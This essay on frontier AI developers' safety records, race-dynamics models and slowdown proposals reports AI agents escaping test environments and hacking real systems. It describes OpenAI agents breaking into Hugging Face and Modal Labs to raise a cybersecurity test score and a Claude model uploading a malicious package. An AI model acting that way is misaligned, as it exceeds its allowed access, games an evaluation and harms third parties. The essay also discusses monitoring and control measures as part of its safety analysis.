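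Independent raters can assess these documents more easily than they can assess companies' conduct. SaferAI grades how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they assign responsibility for managing them. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, uses broader criteria in its AI Safety Index: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety.

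The two scorecards rate Google and Meta differently, probably because SaferAI looks mainly at the written policy and the Index also counts research and testing. Neither scorecard can show whether a company would follow its policy if doing so meant falling behind competitors.

### Agents that left their test environments

Developers' practical controls failed publicly in summer 2026. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the cloud computing company Modal Labs to get a higher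 score on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced his company to pause its model training. Anthropic also slowed down for a while. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune in September 2026 that such temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

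These incidents are better evidence about developers' competence than about their intentions. They are also a poor basis for ranking developers, because one that has disclosed no escapes may have had none or may not have looked for any.

The alarm did show that many people inside the companies are worried. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. That is far more than ten isolated people at each company. But the signatories did not ask their own employers to stop, so signing is weak evidence of what they would do in a dispute with management.

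### Anthropic's six weeks

In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), at the end of November, he described what Anthropic had done about this.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against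 misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would be nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic stopped only the pretraining run and continued the rest of its research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

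Two or three days is a fair measure of how much the delay slows AI down, but Anthropic was also trying to make its model's weights more secure and the model better aligned. Both would be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. Whether the six weeks achieve either will depend on what the reassigned staff get done, and moving them may turn out to be a larger sacrifice than the delay.

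Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every developer, roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's.

Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the same group's forecasting model, so the agreement adds little confidence. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model,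 which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer of 14-day waits so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. Six waits would total 84 days, even if all other research stopped during each one.

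Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record when it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but one morning's trading doesn't show what the delay will eventually cost the company.

Nearly all of this rests on Amodei's own account. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to the next stage anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That is plausible if Anthropic lied outright, but less so if the pause merely came at a convenient time.

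Many people who worry about AI risk remain unconvinced by Anthropic. Several prominent safety researchers left in 2026, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American, for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The delay is evidence against the strongest form of that charge. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) fits the record better, concluding that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

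### What outside evaluators can see

Outsiders used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was itself preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

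In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. The arrangement did not stop METR from publishing an assessment in November that alarmed many people in the field. It covered how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development.

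Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. But the plan OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, was more limited. Four organisations would each examine an agreed part of its work.

OpenAI is bringing in four outside organisations to work on safety. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' safeguards (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire, an interpretability company, will work mainly for OpenAI's internal researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he praised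 the choice of all four organisations (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Evaluators have less freedom to talk to OpenAI's staff than to Anthropic's. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

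Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Talking to employees matters because they can point assessors to problems that nobody thought to include in the scope. Judging by the available terms, Altman has so far kept only part of his promise.

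### The collusion lawsuit

Speaking in favour of caution now carries a legal risk. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

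Antitrust law mainly concerns agreements between companies, so a company that slows down by itself, as Anthropic says it did, should face less legal risk than one that first asks its rivals to slow down too. The lawsuit also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how careful developers are, because a company that stays silent about a slowdown may be indifferent to the danger or may be following its lawyers' advice.

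### Where each developer fits

None of these companies is in Buck Shlegeris's "safety case" regime. OpenAI calls some of its documents "safety cases", but its agents recently broke into other companies' systems, so it cannot yet argue convincingly that its systems are safe. The placements below are judgements, and the evidence for the lower rows is older and more limited.

| Developer | Strongest evidence of care | Strongest evidence against | Closest regime |
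|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining without an incident; gave METR broad access | Dropped its 2023 promise to pause; kept most research running | Rushed but reasonable |
| OpenAI | Paused training after the Hugging Face breach; admitted four assessors | Did not deliver the 20%; narrowed the access it had promised | Between reasonable and unreasonable |
| Google | Published a detailed safety agenda and stricter internal reviews | No comparable public sacrifice | Between the two, with low confidence |
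| Meta and xAI | Published safety frameworks | Low grades; xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report | Rushed and unreasonable |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Little public evidence | Little public evidence | Unknown |

Anthropic is near the lower edge of Greenblatt's Plan C. Its six-week delay is shorter than the two to nine months in that plan and affects only part of the company's work. January will be a good test of whether it belongs there. If Anthropic extended the delay because its safeguards were not ready, even as a competitor pulled ahead, it would clearly belong in Plan C. If it resumed on schedule and could not say what had improved, or abandoned the 14-day wait once a rival overtook it, it would look more like a company that is cautious only while caution requires little sacrifice.

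OpenAI stopped training after a serious breach, whereas Anthropic says it acted before a breach forced it to. OpenAI would move towards the reasonable end if it postponed a training run without an incident prompting it, or if it gave its assessors the access that Altman described in September. Repeated refusals to confirm what employees had told Apollo would point the other way. Outsiders should find out about any such refusals, because Apollo has the right to report them.

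Google's caution is hard to judge because its researchers have explained their safety plans in unusual detail, but the company has revealed little about what it would give up to carry them out. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available, in a version it called experimental, about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model. One well-documented case of its safety team stopping or delaying a valuable product would be more informative than another revision of its safety framework.

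The first sign of care to look for at Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, is a safety report that appears before a launch and changes the launch. Both companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord, and those auditors could provide evidence of this if they are free to publish. DeepSeek and Alibaba may do more safety work than they disclose, so their low grades partly reflect how little they publish. Outside researchers still have to plan as though these two companies will use only public methods that take few resources to apply, because nobody outside can check whether they would use anything else.

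## What racing does to the value of safety research

Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of races to develop dangerous technology. These models help show how much a developer can prioritize safety without being overtaken by a close rival, and how valuable a new safety method is once competitors have reacted to it.

### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety offsets a unit of capability. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

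A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the front-runner leads by Δ. If the front-runner chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the front-runner win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to compete if

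*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The front-runner wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), capped at 1. This matches the paper's result. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the front-runner chooses safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At the same enmity, it chooses full safety if its lead is 0.5 or more.

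This is the safest of several stable outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams gradually cutting safety in response to each other. Teams that begin with full safety would stop at Δ/*e*, but teams that begin recklessly could get stuck at a lower level.

The paper then averages over races in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for a maximum of 2, twice the capability that full safety uses up.

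| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

The percentages are chances of disaster. More teams make the race more dangerous in all these cases. But the paper reports that extra teams reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters far more for winning than cutting corners does. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

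Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about teams' capabilities raised the risk. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability chooses a middling level of safety, whereas a front-runner that discovers a rival just behind it cuts safety sharply. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that information can also lower the risk, because rivals that learn they are far apart compete less. In their model, a race is usually less risky when capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own.

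### What a cheaper method is worth

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a separate parameter for how much capability a team gives up to be safe. They varied how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, which has a similar effect, but they thought the technology largely determined that balance. The calculation below extends their model and does not appear in their paper.

If each unit of safety uses up *k* units of capability, a team's score is *c* − *ks*. The second team can then win only if its safety is more than Δ/*k* below the front-runner's. By the same comparison as before, the front-runner chooses a safety level of Δ/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

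Full safety requires a lead of at least *ke*. In this example, that is 0.5 at the old *k* of 1 and 0.25 at the new *k* of 0.5. A very demanding method, with a *k* of 4, would require a lead of 2, and a front-runner ahead by 0.2 would choose safety of only 0.1. Demanding methods are therefore worthwhile only where leads are large. MIRI's early plan needed a project well ahead of everyone else for the same reason.

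Safety methods that use up less of a developer's lead do little when the race is almost level. If the lead is 0.02, halving the lead needed for each unit of safety raises safety only from 0.04 to 0.08. These methods also add nothing for a front-runner whose lead already allows full safety. They help most when a developer's lead allows some safety but not full safety.

So far, both teams have had the safety method that slows them less. If full safety slows the front-runner by *k*₁ and its rival by *k*₂, the front-runner's safety becomes Δ/(*k*₁ − *k*₂(1 − *e*)), and it chooses full safety if the denominator is zero or negative. The lead Δ is again 0.2 and the enmity *e* is again 0.5.

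| Who can use the cheaper method | Front-runner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 60% |
| Both | 0.80 | 20% |
| Only the front-runner | 1.00 | 0% |
| Only the rival | 0.27 | 73% |

In this model, exportable research is worth most when the front-runner can use it. A method that reaches only the rival does harm because it makes the rival more competitive, and the front-runner cuts safety to stay ahead. Researchers who don't know who is in front can reasonably publish a method for everyone, since this captures most of the benefit without the danger of helping only whoever is behind.

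### When a safety advance raises the risk

In these calculations, somebody always builds the AI, and a safety method changes only how safely they do it. The result can be very different if competitors can wait. Critch made this point informally, arguing that safety research would bring launches forward. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) analyzes it formally for two rival states that want to be first to use a dangerous technology.

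Each state's knowledge grows at random from level 1 to level 3, where the technology becomes completely safe. Until then, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A disaster is worse for a state than losing the race.

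In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. Each use of a weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the risk from using the most powerful version is above roughly 20%, neither state acts while one is behind, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If that risk is below about 17%, both states always use the most powerful version they have.

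In the example, making the powerful version safer can make disaster more likely. At a 22% risk per use, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4%. If a safety advance cuts the risk per use to 16%, that chance rises to about 17%, because both states now use the powerful version, which they had avoided. Even at a 6% risk per use, the chance of disaster would be about 6%, still higher than the original 4%.

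This reversal happens only if the competitors are holding back from their most powerful version and have a weaker one they can build instead. The advance must also be large enough to make them switch to the most powerful version, but too small to make that version really safe. Stafford and colleagues proved the result for two states with equal knowledge, provided that the weaker version is safe enough and works neither too badly nor too well. Their numerical tests suggest that the result usually also holds when one state is ahead.

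In the model, greater enmity between competitors never lowers the risk, but it makes safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already using the dangerous version. When enmity is low, competitors are more cautious, and a safety advance has to be larger before it does more good than harm.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker version of the technology safer so that states will choose it instead. They do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful. Their paper is a preliminary draft. Where the model allows several outcomes, they report the one with the least risk.

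The conditions probably don't hold for most safety work at AI companies, which already use their most capable models internally and usually release them within months. They hold when a company is delaying a system's release for a specific safety reason, as Anthropic is doing until its filters against misuse improve.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a larger lead can also make the race more dangerous. A state that is behind can gamble on technology it barely understands and still win, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a team that is far behind gives up. If enmity is high and the lagging state's technology works fairly well, the race is more dangerous with one state behind than with both level. Stafford and colleagues compare the lagging state to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

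All of this assumes that the United States and China are both racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so.

### Safety progress that encourages restraint

Safety research can also make competitors slow down, even if they care only about profit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

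A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The outcome depends on λ, a single number that measures how dangerous an all-out race would be.

| Danger of an all-out race | Which behaviour can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
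| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing at full speed whatever happens |

In this model, firms with equal capabilities are pacing when they stay at the safety threshold and advance only as fast as it does. Pacing carries no risk of disaster. In the middle range, both firms would usually be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if its rival is determined to race.

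Suppose α is 2 and β is 1, as in Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and λ is a constant 0.3 past the threshold. If *g* is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If safety research speeds up and *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms can pace but will not race regardless. Faster safety progress lets a firm grow almost as quickly within the threshold as beyond it, so it gains less by taking the risk.

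But the same formulas give the opposite result for research that only makes crossing the threshold less dangerous. If *g* stays at 0.9 and researchers reduce λ from 0.3 to 0.05, the firms go back to racing and move from a path with no risk to one with a small, permanent risk.

The kind of safety progress researchers make therefore matters. A reliable way to align more capable models would raise the threshold. Safeguards that limit the damage from a misaligned model may mostly reduce the danger beyond the threshold, and so make racing more attractive. The distinction is less clear in practice, since good safeguards can also let a company use a more capable system safely. Both firms in the model know where the threshold is, but nobody knows where the real one is.

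Fudenberg and Koh also studied firms that can hide their progress until they release a product. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay between progress and release is short. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival can respond, and a longer delay means a larger lead. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could help by revealing internal progress sooner.

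This is almost the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. In their model, teams choose a level of safety once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, firms keep watching each other and can punish a rival that breaks away. Real companies make decisions repeatedly, so the newer model is probably a better guide to whether transparency helps.

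### How much of the benefit racing takes back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three companies. The race runs from the first AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company would ruin all three.

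The three racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three and maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. If just one company adopted that slower pace, the risk would fall only to 57%, even though its rivals would slow down somewhat.

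Gan then made safety research more productive and let the companies respond.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the original speed | Risk after companies speed up | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice | 32% | 44% | 29% |

Better safety research still helps a lot, but the companies use part of the improvement to go faster. Requiring every company to devote more computing power to safety has a similar effect. If the share rises from 5% to 25%, the companies use all the rest for capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

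If Gan's figures are roughly right, the risk reduction from using a method, the last term in the earlier product, should be about 30% smaller for a builder in a race. A method that would cut risk by 10 percentage points at a fixed speed would cut it by about 7 in a race. Racing does not change the ranking of two research programmes if it reduces the benefit of both by the same proportion, but it makes work on slowing the race more valuable relative to either.

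The figures depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to spend 50% on research. So the model is not evidence that real companies race this hard. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. Coordination still helps a great deal in that case, but there is much less risk to remove. The 30% loss comes only from the higher-risk case.

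In Gan's main calculations, the risk also rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. It also finds that, beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off.

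In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the industry is above or below that critical size. A donor or investor who gives a careful company more computing power therefore cannot assume that some of it will make the world safer. These models agree about the number of firms, which is some evidence, but they all assume that arriving first brings a large reward.

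### An experiment with pairs of people

The models assume that competitors calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people did in a simple version of such a race. Participants played in pairs, and each chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved them forward by 1.5 and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

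Choosing Unsafe increased a player's own risk of a setback, which applied if that player won or tied. The maximum risk, for a player who always chose Unsafe, was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

The results did not support either prediction the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

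The clearest other pattern was that participants responded to their opponent's choices. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it (*p* = 0.002). Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

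A two-player game can show that people copy a rival's risky behaviour even when the rules and rewards stay the same, but not how strongly an AI company would react. A company has a board, employees and months to think, and unlike the players, it can negotiate or pay for safety research. The setback in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the danger that matters most in AI would harm everyone. People might be more careful with a shared disaster, or less careful if they thought their rival would cause it anyway.

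The way participants responded to their opponents fits Fudenberg and Koh's picture, in which restraint depends on what each side sees the other do. The failed prediction about risk also matters to researchers who hope evidence of danger will persuade companies to slow down. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to people already in a race. But both figures are so high that the experiment provides little evidence of how they would react to learning that a risk was 20% rather than 2%.

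## What changes if governments take charge

In Gan's model of three racing companies, a common rule on speed removed most of the risk of catastrophe. Companies that made such a rule among themselves would risk an antitrust lawsuit, so the rule would probably have to come from governments, though governments can also join the race.

State involvement could take the form of light rules for private builders, a national project, or an international slowdown.

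Under light regulation, competition still determines how much time safety researchers have. Companies decide who does the research and who may read it, except where the law requires them to publish results or admit auditors. They can accept safety measures that add expense, delay development or reduce performance if all their rivals must adopt them too, but foreign rivals may be exempt, and few companies will volunteer to do much more.

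A national project would have no domestic rivals. It could use its whole lead over other countries for safety work, if its leaders wanted to and if the project didn't provoke those countries into racing harder. It would probably restrict its research to people with security clearances.

An international slowdown could give researchers years or decades. Builders could accept a high safety tax because their competitors would face the same limits. Proposals differ on who could do the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for MIRI, would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. The AI Futures Project wants frontier companies to publish their research.

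### MIRI's four scenarios

After MIRI turned to policy, its governance team catalogued about 400 open research questions. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) grouped the questions under four scenarios and rated the dangers of each scenario. One danger is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers, such as a global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in | A question it makes urgent |
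|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | How can governments use controls on chips to enforce a long moratorium? |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High | Which safety research should be ready for the project's AI systems to carry out? |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium | How can developers protect model weights from theft? |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Will projects be secure against terrorists but still open to sabotage by rival states? |

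In the sabotage scenario, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to attack each other's projects. Researchers would gain time but couldn't tell how much, because the arrangement lasts only while each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it. This uncertainty favours safety methods that are useful at any moment over ones that need a guaranteed decade.

Barnett and Scher recommend only the halt. They think superintelligence built soon would be misaligned by default, which explains most of their high ratings for the risk of loss of control. Someone more optimistic about alignment would lower those ratings, but would still have to worry that a national project might start a war.

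They have seen no credible account of how the light-touch scenario could last. They argue that governments will want more control once private companies' systems matter to national security. If they are right, today's companies may no longer be the ones building advanced AI by the time a researcher finishes a method designed for them.

Some of Barnett and Scher's questions matter in every scenario. Forecasts of how much computing power a frontier model needs would help enforce a halt, measure a national lead or estimate how quickly a rival could catch up. Other questions are much more specific, such as how a national project would recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous. Barnett and Scher marked some questions as best suited to people inside government or AI companies, so outsiders can't work on the whole list.

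### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It tells a year-by-year story in which the United States makes wise decisions and other countries behave as the forecasters would expect. The group recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States adopts the plan, after an election dominated by AI |
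| Early 2030s | Companies train more capable models in monitored data centres, below a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| About 2035 | Models match top human experts at almost all tasks, and capabilities nearly stop rising |
| 2038 | Developers have standard procedures for making a model honest |
| 2040 | The handoff takes place, and superintelligence follows |

Without a deal, the group's scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030.

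In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China begin by declaring their computing infrastructure, and new training runs pause worldwide. Training resumes after long negotiations, once frontier companies have agreed to publish their algorithms. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how the plan is enforced in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so the two governments can control where new ones go. They trace existing chips through sales records, move them to licensed data centres and send inspectors to each other's sites.

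Existing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep building the models. Under the plan's "total research transparency", they publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers stay private. All safety research becomes exportable by default. A company also has less reason to race for a better algorithm if its competitors will get it too.

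During the pause that begins around 2035, huge numbers of AI systems work on alignment. Their developers don't have to trust them completely, because the systems run in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Developers also keep the models' written reasoning readable, because they aren't in a race that would pressure them to give it up. The plan therefore relies on AI control at first, so experiments on control and monitoring become more valuable alongside theory.

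Alexander argues that the pause cannot last indefinitely because treaties break down, hidden projects make progress, and better chips and algorithms eventually let people train dangerous systems on equipment too small to find. As an example of a short-lived treaty, he points to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The plan therefore gives researchers a decade or two.

### What a pause does for theory

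Even ten extra years would greatly improve the prospects of slow research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theoretical programme has a 3% chance each year of producing something usable. Its chance of being ready in time is 11% if superintelligence is four years away and 35% if it is fourteen years away. An experimental method with a 50% chance each year would go from 94% to almost 100%, so the delay would barely change its prospects.

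Theoretical safety research is also more likely to apply to the AI that gets built. In Alexander's best case, researchers use the pause to replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI, and prove that it is aligned or at least accepts correction. Researchers would then be able to choose the AI's design again, which MIRI's original programme depended on.

If AI systems do most of this work, however, they may produce in months what a human theorist could have produced by 2035. The most lasting human contribution would be a clear statement of the problem and a way to recognise a wrong answer. MIRI's Nate Soares thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, but that attempting Plan A could still help because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop completely.

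The scenario includes an alternative, Plan S, which is a complete stop. Plan S would favour theory even more strongly, since researchers would have no new frontier models to experiment on. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* counts this as a disadvantage because it would slow some of the more promising safety research. The reviewer also expects Plan S to be less politically stable, because Plan A would pay each American a $45,000 dividend in 2032 from AI-driven growth.

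A slowdown also makes some theoretical research more dangerous, because that research could make intelligent systems easier to design, as Soares and Fallenstein conceded. Plan A holds back improvements in algorithms, and an insight that let a small computer do the work of a large one could end the deal. If a frontier company discovered it, the transparency rules would require the company to publish it.

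### Verification has to come first

Methods for checking that countries are keeping an agreement matter because they make a slowdown possible, which raises the chance that all the slower kinds of safety research will be ready in time. They do little to make an AI system safe directly.

Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. If a government wanted a deal in 2029 and nobody had started, full monitoring might not be ready until 2031, a year after superintelligence arrives in the no-deal scenario. The two countries would need a cruder way to stop training in the meantime. Researchers who think a deal is even modestly likely therefore have reason to start preparing the equipment before politicians ask for it.

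The AI Futures Project's list of follow-up work, *Additional research for Plan A*, gives a good idea of which research becomes valuable. It includes verification, detecting hidden projects, the structure of American regulation and the economics of very fast growth. Many of these topics matter only if something like Plan A happens, which the group considers unlikely. Verification is a more promising topic than most of them because work on it also makes the deal more likely.

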